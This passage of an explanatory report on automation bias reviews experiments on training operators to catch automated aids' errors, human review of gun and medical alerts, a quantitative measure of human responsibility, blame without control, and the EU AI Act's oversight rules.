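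| Own answer first | Impossible (inference) | Use it for hard cases and people who over-rely (exploratory experiment: timed puzzles) | Use it where delay does little harm (inference) |
| Questions and reasons to doubt | Settle them beforehand (inference) | Show one short reason to doubt (inference) | Use both when most alerts are false (inference) |
| Explanation | Leave it out (inference) | Show it only if checking it is quick (inference) | Don't count on it to expose errors (experiment: car prices) |
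| Merged alerts | Show one alert per event (inference) | Show one alert with all the pictures (inference) | Let staff separate the pictures again (inference) |
| Cancellation | Review before sending, since a correction would come too late (inference) | Put it on the picture itself (inference) | Also send it by every route the alarm took (inference) |

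## Training methods and what they change

Training happens in advance, so unlike most changes to a display, it takes no time away from the decision. It can have four aims, and a course can achieve one but fail at the others. People can learn that a system makes mistakes; a call-taker, for instance, might be told that four alerts in five are false. They can learn when it makes them, for example when a caller describes a dying person's gasps as breathing. They can practise responding to a mistake, such as by asking again about breathing even though no alert has come. And they can maintain their ability to recognise a cardiac arrest unaided, for the calls the software misses.

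### Telling people that the system makes mistakes

A written warning is the cheapest kind of training. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested two such warnings on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who used a dashboard to choose five of ten job applicants. The applicants' ratings supposedly came from an AI, and the researchers had planted three errors in them for each of two jobs. One group read that similar systems can make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. Another read that data protection law required them to verify the ratings, and that they were responsible for the decision and would have to explain it afterwards. A third group got only basic instructions.

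For the first job, people warned about errors opened an average of 15.2 pages of detail about the applicants, compared with 8.3 in the group with basic instructions. People reminded of their responsibility reported feeling more responsible, but they opened 10.5 pages, which was not significantly more than the group with basic instructions. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier research that may explain this, in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they decided but not when they were responsible for the outcome.

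The extra checking did not lead to better choices. For the first job, people warned about errors picked an average of 4.39 of the five best applicants, compared with 4.10 for people given basic instructions. For the second job, the averages were 4.39 and 4.46. Neither difference was significant, but averages above four out of five left little room for improvement. For the second job, the warned group checked significantly more only in the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which could not reveal the planted errors. A general warning can increase checking without directing it to where the errors can be found.

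The warned group also rated their own decisions more highly. This may partly reflect their extra checking, since two of the four questions behind the rating asked how thoroughly they had checked. The higher ratings would be worrying if the warning had made the group overconfident.

### Meeting the mistakes in practice

People seem to learn more from experiencing a failure than from hearing about one. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults during practice.

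In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alert for the tenth. Of the students who had met such failures during practice, 18% overlooked the fault, compared with 80% of the others. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 18% of the first group and 22% of the second overlooked it. The second group had apparently learned about as much from one real miss as the first had from practice, but in a hospital, learning that way could kill a patient.

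When the aid announced the last fault but gave the wrong diagnosis, 74% of students followed it, and those who had practised with missed faults did so at almost the same rate as the others. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students who had met wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. The 2008 results come from only 23 students, so the percentages are rough, but both experiments suggest that practice with one kind of failure does not prepare people for the other. If the same is true of bag screeners, practising with misplaced frames will not prepare them for frames that fail to appear.

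A single failure can be enough to change behaviour. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 88 students a similar aid. For half of them, its first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then worked correctly for either half an hour or two hours before giving every student a wrong diagnosis. This is how many followed it:

| Time working with the aid | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
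|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes (5 correct diagnoses) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 2 hours (20 correct diagnoses) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20% of students who had not seen the aid fail earlier followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had. An early failure sharply reduced students' trust in the aid, and they kept checking its diagnoses even as their trust slowly recovered. Over the two hours, they looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, while students who had seen no failure looked at 92%. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. The checking supports this, but the errors are weaker evidence because the two groups' error rates were almost equal after two hours.

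None of these experiments measured the effect for longer than two hours. A school principal may go a month or more between alerts, so the effect of a single practice session could easily have worn off by the next alert.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with the later results if "prevented" means eliminated, since exposure to failures made errors less common but some students still made them.

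### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

The evidence for long courses is no better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Its 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, now an old model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

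The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases when all the AI's suggestions were sound and 76.1% when half were flawed. Bad advice still affected the doctors despite their training. But some of this gap would remain even if they had judged every suggestion perfectly, because a doctor who rejects a flawed suggestion still has to solve the case without help, while doctors in the other group had sound advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how much of the gap was automation bias.

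The study also cannot show whether the course helped, because every doctor in it had taken the course. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, since all 60 doctors in the trial had received AI training. Untrained doctors might have done just as well with the flawed suggestions, or much worse.

Medical expertise may protect doctors from automation bias more than knowledge about AI does. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that residents at the higher level of training had 91% lower odds of automation bias. The sample was tiny, but experienced radiologists were also better at resisting wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Someone who knows what a tumour looks like can use that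 knowledge to tell when the software is wrong, and a general course on AI does not teach it.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, recommends that clinicians practise in simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice. The experiments with engineering students support this, provided the simulations also include dangers the AI fails to flag.

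### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age who had also attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

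In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, and the public did so 9.0% of the time. These figures include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for several differences between the groups.

The paper suggests that military education and experience with AI may explain the gap, but acknowledges that it cannot prove this. The groups differed in many other ways:

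| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Where they came from | One academy | Nine countries |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Education in science or engineering | 59% | 36% |
| Correct answers in untimed practice | 77% | 52% |
| Score for knowledge of AI (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.27 |

The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point or tested before their training, so any of these differences could have caused the gap. So could whatever leads a person to apply to a military academy and be admitted.

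The most serious problem is that the public's practice scores were barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. People who can't do a task have good reason to take advice, so the public's higher rate of taking it is not clearly automation bias. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure ability only roughly, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the effect. A much stronger study would randomly assign half of a year's cadets to take an AI course first, then test everyone before the other half took it.

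The paper also reports that cadets and the public rejected good AI advice equally often, in about 45% of rounds. But judging by the number of rounds counted, this figure seems to include rounds in which people already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change, so it is a poor measure of distrust of AI.

The cadets paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was supposedly still under way. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. This habit is useful for anyone who works with an overlay, but the survey can't show where the cadets acquired it.

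### Fake threats among real bags

Bag screeners get regular practice during their normal work through threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that a screener who does not spot the weapon in time gets a message that they have missed a projected image. Screeners also get a message when they find a projected image or report a threat in a bag without one. The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, quotes a 1964 work in which the psychologist Donald Broadbent described similar suggestions for people who monitored radar.

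Besides making threats less rare, projection helps screeners stay vigilant by revealing misses they would otherwise never discover. It probably offsets only part of the low-prevalence effect, because threats that appear in 2–4% of bags are still rare. Some projected images also look unrealistic, so screeners may learn to recognise the projection instead of the weapon.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note that many airports also use the system to measure how well screeners detect threats. Measuring one person takes many images. A screener who finds 80% of threats in the long run could, by luck alone, score anywhere from about 64% to 96% on 25 projected images. On 400 images, the range narrows to between 76% and 84%, but at one projection in every 50 bags, that means screening 20,000 bags. A low score in one week is therefore weak evidence that a screener is performing poorly. The airport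 also has to count false alarms, because someone who stopped every bag would get a perfect detection score.

Projection could also train screeners to cope with detection software's mistakes. An airport could project some threats without a frame, then compare how often each screener finds them with the software on and off. This would measure errors of omission directly. It would also expose screeners to software failures every few days, which matters if the effect of one failure fades.

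### When the alert changes what people see

Police training has to deal with how dispatch reports affect an officer's perception of an object. Taylor, whose simulator experiment showed how strong this effect can be, thinks it is unrealistic to expect dispatchers to withhold a report of a weapon or officers to disregard it. Force Science News recounts two shootings he cites. In one, an officer sent to a man "brandishing a knife" killed a man who approached him with a pen. In the other, police responding to a report of an elderly man with a revolver killed a man who had pulled a wooden crucifix from his pocket.

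No published experiment appears to have tested whether warning officers about false reports reduces mistaken shootings. Dobos and colleagues warned all the Australian cadets in their study that the AI labels could be wrong, so they had no unwarned group for comparison. In Johnson's experiments, people who tried to ignore false weapon warnings failed to do so.

The spacecraft simulation offers another reason to doubt that instruction is enough, because some students checked the readings as instructed but did not take them in. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis in the 2012 experiment, five had opened every reading that could have exposed it. Four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the display had shown a much lower one.

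Distance and cover can reduce errors without correcting the officer's perception, because they give the officer time to wait for more evidence. In the earlier worked example of the drift diffusion model, a false warning gave a 25% chance of shooting an unarmed man. If the officer doubles the threshold for deciding, the chance falls to 13%, even though the warning distorts the evidence as much as before. The average decision then takes 0.76 seconds instead of 0.22.

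Cover makes that half-second safer if the man has a gun. Distance is a mixed benefit, because a phone looks a quarter as large at 20 metres as it does at 5, and so is harder to tell from a gun. The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody appears to have tested the advice by randomly assigning some officers to cover in a simulator like Taylor's. But training officers to approach in a way that leaves them time seems more promising than training them to discount what they have heard.

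### Keeping the unaided skill

People may also lose skills when a machine does the work for them. In the first of their two 2012 experiments, Manzey and colleagues had 56 students run the life-support system by hand, then with one of three aids or none, then by hand again. One aid only diagnosed faults, another also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out those actions once the student approved. Students who had either of the first two aids, or none, got better at stabilising the system by hand, but those who had the third did not improve in the same way.

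All the groups got better at diagnosing faults, even though every aid diagnosed them for the students. This may be because the students kept checking the aid's diagnoses and so kept practising. The experiment lasted only hours, so it found a lack of improvement more than a loss of established skill.

At work, the loss of skill could build up over years. Medical Economics reported in 2026 that declining skill had already been documented among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI that marks possible growths on live video.

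Emergency call centres could use old recordings to keep dispatchers in practice. The Copenhagen recordings include 136 cardiac arrests that both the dispatchers and the software missed. Working through these calls without alerts would let dispatchers practise recognising cardiac arrest unaided and show them where the software tends to fail. Trainers would need to mix in many ordinary calls so that dispatchers don't learn to expect cardiac arrest far too often.

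## What makes the human decision meaningful

Human judgment is meaningful when the decision rests on the person's own evidence and can change the outcome. Dispatchers who can still recognise a cardiac arrest unaided have a chance of noticing one that the software missed. If they lose that skill, they can only go along with the screen, even though the decision is formally theirs.

People can take part in a decision without meeting that definition. Under the district's procedures, the principal of Kenwood High School received the gun alert only for awareness, so she was present but had nothing to decide. A nurse who clicks "accept" on every sepsis alert adds nothing that software couldn't. An organisation can also blame somebody for an outcome they had no real chance to change.

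### Four conditions for a human safeguard

Omnilert defended its gun detection partly by saying that trained people review what the software flags. This kind of defence works only if the reviewers have time to judge, have evidence from outside the system, can tell when the system is wrong, and can override it without penalty. Even then, the protection is partial, because reviewers don't see what the software misses. Kahn and colleagues conclude from their case studies that having a person take part in the machine's decisions, known as a "human in the loop", cannot prevent every accident.

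Split-second work most obviously fails to meet the condition of time. A driver who is warned just in time to brake cannot first consider whether the warning is right. But judgment can begin before the alert. A driver who has been watching the road already knows whether the next lane is free, and a police team can agree before an operation what would justify a stop. Such preparation helps much less when an officer meets a stranger unexpectedly.

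Sometimes people lack time to decide because someone else chose the pace. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss reports that Israeli analysts spent only a few seconds on some of the targets proposed by Lavender, an AI system used in the Gaza war. They argue that if the analysts had no time to verify a target, the wrongful deaths resulted from wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias. Better training for the analysts would not fix a pace that their commanders had set.

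Reviewers often lack independent evidence because they look at the same picture the software analyzed. When people do have other evidence, they may not use it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Mosier in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Although other cockpit instruments contradicted this advice, 75% of the pilots with that checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist.

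A person's own evidence can come from knowing the situation, not only from another camera or gauge. A teacher may know that the theatre group is rehearsing with a prop sword, and a nurse may know that a patient has just climbed the stairs. The review is probably a formality if nobody can name anything the reviewer knows that the software doesn't.

People are also poor at telling a system's errors from its successes. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people changed their answers about equally often whether the system was right or wrong. A reviewer who can barely tell the difference may do more harm than good, depending on how often the alerts are right. Suppose a reviewer rejects 20% of false alerts and 5% of correct ones:

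| Share of alerts that are right | False alerts rejected, per thousand alerts | Correct alerts rejected, per thousand alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 45 |
| 50% | 100 | 25 |
| 1% | 198 | 0.5 |

In the top row, the reviewer is worth having only if acting on a false alert does more than twice as much harm as ignoring a correct one. In the bottom row, the same reviewer is worth having unless ignoring a correct alert does about 400 times as much harm as acting on a false one. So a mediocre reviewer can be harmful when the system is nearly always right, but very useful for gun alerts, which are mostly false.

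People can also do better than the example suggests if they know where the system tends to fail, even if they can't spot individual errors. The Copenhagen software often missed cardiac arrests when there was a language barrier. A dispatcher who knows this can give less weight to the absence of an alert when the caller is struggling with the language.

People may be formally allowed to override a system but not free to do so in practice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think software that predicts reoffending was particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. The paper also describes NarxCare, a system that advises American doctors on prescribing. Doctors who depart from its recommendations risk a reputation as "overprescribers" and could lose their licences.

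Organisations can reasonably object that people who can override freely will also override good alerts. Airport screeners, for example, often overrode frames that correctly marked hidden bombs. That is a reason to examine overrides, and equally to examine decisions to follow the system. Supervisors could review samples of both and judge them by what the person knew at the time. These reviews won't completely remove the pressure to follow alerts. After a disaster, an ignored alert is easy to find in the records and hard to explain, while someone who followed a false alert can usually say that they followed procedure.

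### Measuring the person's contribution

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to put a number on the human share of a decision. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an event has several possible outcomes with probabilities $p$, its entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum p\log_2 p$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event with a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. Let $Y$ be the machine's output, such as alert or no alert, and $X$ the person's action. When the person makes the final choice, their responsibility is

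$$\text{responsibility}=\frac{H(X\mid Y)}{H(X)}=\frac{H(X,Y)-H(Y)}{H(X)}$$

The numerator is the uncertainty about the person's action that remains once we know what the machine reported. If the alert completely determines what the person does, no uncertainty remains and the responsibility is zero. The responsibility is one if the person's action doesn't depend on what the machine reports.

Say that software flags 20 of every 100 clips from a school's cameras, and a validator calls the police about half of the flagged clips and none of the others. That makes 10 calls per 100 clips, so the entropy of the validator's action is 0.47 bits. For the 80 unflagged clips, no uncertainty remains. For the 20 flagged ones, a call is as uncertain as a coin toss, which leaves an average of 0.20 bits per clip. The validator's responsibility is 0.20 divided by 0.47, or 43%. Other validators would score differently:

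| What the validator does | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Calls the police about every flagged clip and no others | 0% |
| Does the same but rejects one flagged clip in 100 | 2% |
| Rejects half of the flagged clips | 43% |
| Calls about one clip in ten, whether or not the software flagged it | 100% |

These numbers measure influence, not the quality of the judgment. A validator who decided each flagged clip by coin toss would also score 43%. If 99% of the flags were right, a validator who caught every wrong one would score 2% while preventing every mistaken police response. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a validator is useless, although a score of zero means the validator never changes anything.

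Douer and Meyer then calculated the responsibility score for a perfectly rational weapons operator whose evidence was independent of the machine's. They compared the two by sensitivity ($d'$), the ability to tell targets from everything else. Responsibility fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and almost to zero when it was three times as sensitive. When the two were equally sensitive and both fairly accurate, responsibility was between 40% and 60%.

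The Copenhagen dispatchers and their software are close to that last case, since each had a $d'$ of about 2.9 on the recorded calls. But the dispatchers' share would probably be lower than in the model, because the software analyzed the same conversation they heard.

Responsibility also depends on whether the person and the machine's designers weigh errors the same way. In the model, an operator whose machine was three times as sensitive as they were had less than 10% of the responsibility when those priorities matched. The share rose to between 40% and 50% when the operator's evidence threshold for acting was more than ten times the machine's, or less than a tenth of it. Omnilert's monitoring staff fit this pattern well, since they reject nearly everything the permissive software flags. A reviewer can contribute a lot even to a sensitive system if it is set to flag almost anything.

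The model doesn't include time, which limits what it can show about split-second decisions. In the model, it makes no difference whether a machine waits for the operator's approval or goes ahead unless the operator stops it. It could make a large difference when the operator has only two seconds to decide, because an operator who hasn't finished thinking by then blocks the action in the first design and allows it in the second.

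### Blame without control

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. Sensors there alert the control room when one of 30 milk containers is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a full container is empty. Flushing a full container ruins the milk and costs an average of 5,040 shekels. If the alert was right, going to check the container first costs about 750 shekels in lost production.

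Because sensor faults are rare, 99.975% of the alerts are correct. Operators estimated they could tell from memory whether a container was empty 90% of the time. Even when an operator thinks the container is full, it is still 99.8% likely to be empty, so pressing the button loses about 11 shekels on average, while going to look costs nearly 750. The best operator therefore always obeys the alert and, by Douer and Meyer's measure, has no responsibility for the outcome.

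The researchers described an accident of this kind to five people at the factory. The control-room operator thought the operator in the story had mostly acted correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible for the loss, and the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker took similar views. The supervisor said the operator could have called for advice. But by the factory's figures, a one-minute call before each flush would cost about 50 shekels in delay to prevent an average loss of just over one shekel.

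Five people are too few to establish a general tendency. But *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports laboratory experiments in which people's sense of responsibility also did not mainly follow how much the human had contributed.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the moral and legal blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator similarly absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisation behind it. Douer and Meyer add that designers often keep a human in the loop to deal with unexpected events, even when no human could deal with them.

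Kahn and colleagues describe an extreme example that did not involve AI. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches. Investigators were more willing to believe that hundreds of them were thieves than that the software was faulty.

Kahn and colleagues note, however, that people often blame the software after accidents involving self-driving features, even when the driver misused it. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. A person who had the time, evidence and power to act differently can fairly share the blame. Elish's argument is strongest when the person lacked these.

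### Whether deference wrongs the operator

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that automation bias can harm operators even if nobody blames them, by undermining their ability to act on their own judgment. The argument concerns the strong kind of bias, in which the operator has seen the contrary evidence.

In the paper's example, software classifies a lump in a patient's lung as benign. The radiologist sees irregular edges, knows the patient has smoked heavily, and concludes that the lump is probably not benign. But the radiologist regards the software as the greater authority and sends the patient home. The radiologist is acting against their own belief, and people who do that are not governing themselves.

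One objection is that the radiologist may have weighed the software's opinion as further evidence. The radiologist can see two warning signs and also know that the software is usually right. They contradict themselves only if they still think the lump is dangerous after taking everything into account. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that this part of the argument doesn't cover people who are unsure of their own assessment. They reply that a person who keeps abandoning correct judgments for wrong advice, and never trusts the system any less, has stopped revising their beliefs in response to evidence. A long series of such mistakes might show this, though a single one would not.

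An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which the paper cites, suggests that people do defer to AI advice against their own assessment. Players decided whether to cooperate with a partner after studying the partner's record. Among those who thought the partner was very likely to opt out, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when an AI advised them to. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. No lives were at stake in the game, and some players may reasonably have thought the AI knew something they didn't.

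Another part of the argument is that the problem lies more in the workplace than in the operator's own thinking. If people must write a long justification whenever they disagree with the software, and rarely get to practise without it, they may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide. Strong automation bias is therefore partly caused by the organisation, and warning individual operators would not remove that cause.

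Jovchevski and colleagues also think that operators owe anyone facing a life-changing decision reasons that concern that person's own case, and "the system is usually right" is not such a reason. On this view, a wrong decision by a person who merely approves the machine's output can be morally worse than the same decision by a machine that an organisation has openly put in charge, because the person was there to treat the output as open to question.

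Many patients would presumably prefer a correct diagnosis to an independently reasoned one. The paper accepts that it can be rational to defer to a system that clearly outperforms people at a task they can't check in a reasonable time. The argument based on what people are owed seems much stronger for an arrest. When Shaun Thompson showed identification to the officers who stopped him in London, he gave them a reason specific to his case, and the general accuracy of face recognition was a poor answer to it.

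### Let the machine act, decide earlier, or show no alert

If a person can't make a meaningful decision in the time available, a designer can remove the decision instead of keeping it as a formality. Douer and Meyer expect this choice to become unavoidable as machines improve. They warn that keeping humans in the loop as systems become more capable may only satisfy regulators, with no real effect on what the systems do.

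Letting the machine act makes most sense when the person could only follow the alert, the right response is nearly always the same, and a mistaken response does little harm. Automatic braking against rear-end crashes largely meets these conditions. So does sending every flagged bag to a secondary search, since a false alarm delays a passenger by only a few minutes. Automating the response also makes it clearer who is responsible, because the maker and whoever set the threshold can no longer blame a person who pressed a button. Automation doesn't suit an arrest or a shooting, where a mistake can do severe and lasting harm and the decision depends on things that cameras pick up poorly.

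Moving the decision earlier keeps it with a human, but one who has more time. An officer on the street can do little more than compare a face with a photograph. A supervisor with the file can decide days beforehand whether the person belongs on the watch list, how close a match has to be, and whether a match justifies a question or an arrest. Similarly, a doctor can set a patient's alarm limits on admission. Nobody can prepare for an individual gun alert, but a reviewer can at least finish checking it before anyone else is told. The weakness of all these arrangements is that the facts may change after the decision. A court may have withdrawn the warrant that morning, for example, so the officer on the spot still needs the power not to act on a match.

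Showing no alert is the right choice when the alert would make decisions worse on balance. In Taylor's simulator, false reports of a gun led to more mistaken shootings, and officers never failed to shoot the armed man even without a report. These results suggest that a last-second "gun" label in an officer's glasses could cause mistaken shootings without preventing any failures to shoot. The results are not evidence against alerting officers earlier, when they can still use the information to keep their distance and take cover. In Johnson's faster task, however, a correct warning did reduce failures to shoot armed men, so it remains unclear whether showing no alert is better even in the final second.

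There is also a good case for giving no alerts where the danger is so rare that almost every alert will be false and each false alert burdens an innocent person. The British Transport Police's station trial, whose only alert was wrong, may be an example. An organisation that is unsure whether alerts help can withhold a random half of them and compare the results, as the Copenhagen researchers did, provided that withholding them is ethical. If people decide just as well without the alerts, there is little reason to interrupt them.

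### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Suppliers must also enable them to "remain aware" of their possible automation bias.

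None of these rules apply yet, because the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Most of the technical standards meant to help companies comply are still in development.

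Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias when it could have regulated the risk itself. The article also makes the supplier responsible for enabling that awareness, although some causes of the bias, such as how an employer organises the work, are outside the supplier's control. A separate article requires employers to assign oversight to competent people, but they don't have to enable awareness of the bias. Enforcement will also be difficult because a regulator often cannot establish what an unbiased person would have decided.

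The experiments support the objection about awareness. When Kupfer and colleagues warned participants that an AI could make mistakes, the participants checked more but did not choose significantly better. Article 14 also guarantees the power to override but does not address penalties for using it, and it does not explicitly require that overseers have enough time or any evidence of their own. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias, which could fill some of these gaps.

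American regulation of clinical software takes account of how much time clinicians have to decide. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that a 2016 law exempts software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds that they may be unable to do so when a decision is time-critical, so software for urgent decisions may not qualify.

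The latest version of the FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not legally binding. It dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), which analyses the 6 January text, reports that the FDA had moved its point about time-critical decisions to the criterion on independent review but left its overall approach unchanged. It also notes that the FDA had not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Deciding how to respond to a sepsis warning in an emergency department probably does, while deciding how to respond to a reminder to offer a vaccine probably doesn't.

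The AI Act already restricts police decisions based on live face recognition. Article 5, which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces, has applied since February 2025 and forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on a person that is based solely on the output of a real-time biometric identification system. Police therefore may not arrest someone on a match alone, but it is less clear whether a brief stop has an "adverse legal effect", or how much additional evidence is enough.

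Article 14 will also require at least two competent people to separately confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement and border control if they consider it disproportionate. Two people who compare the same pair of photographs are also likely to make the same mistakes.

In the United States, the Detroit settlement over Robert Williams's arrest is narrower, since it applies only to one city's police and only to arrests based on photo line-ups. Neither that settlement nor the EU's biometric rules would have covered the alert at Kenwood, because the software there was scanning for guns and did not identify anyone.
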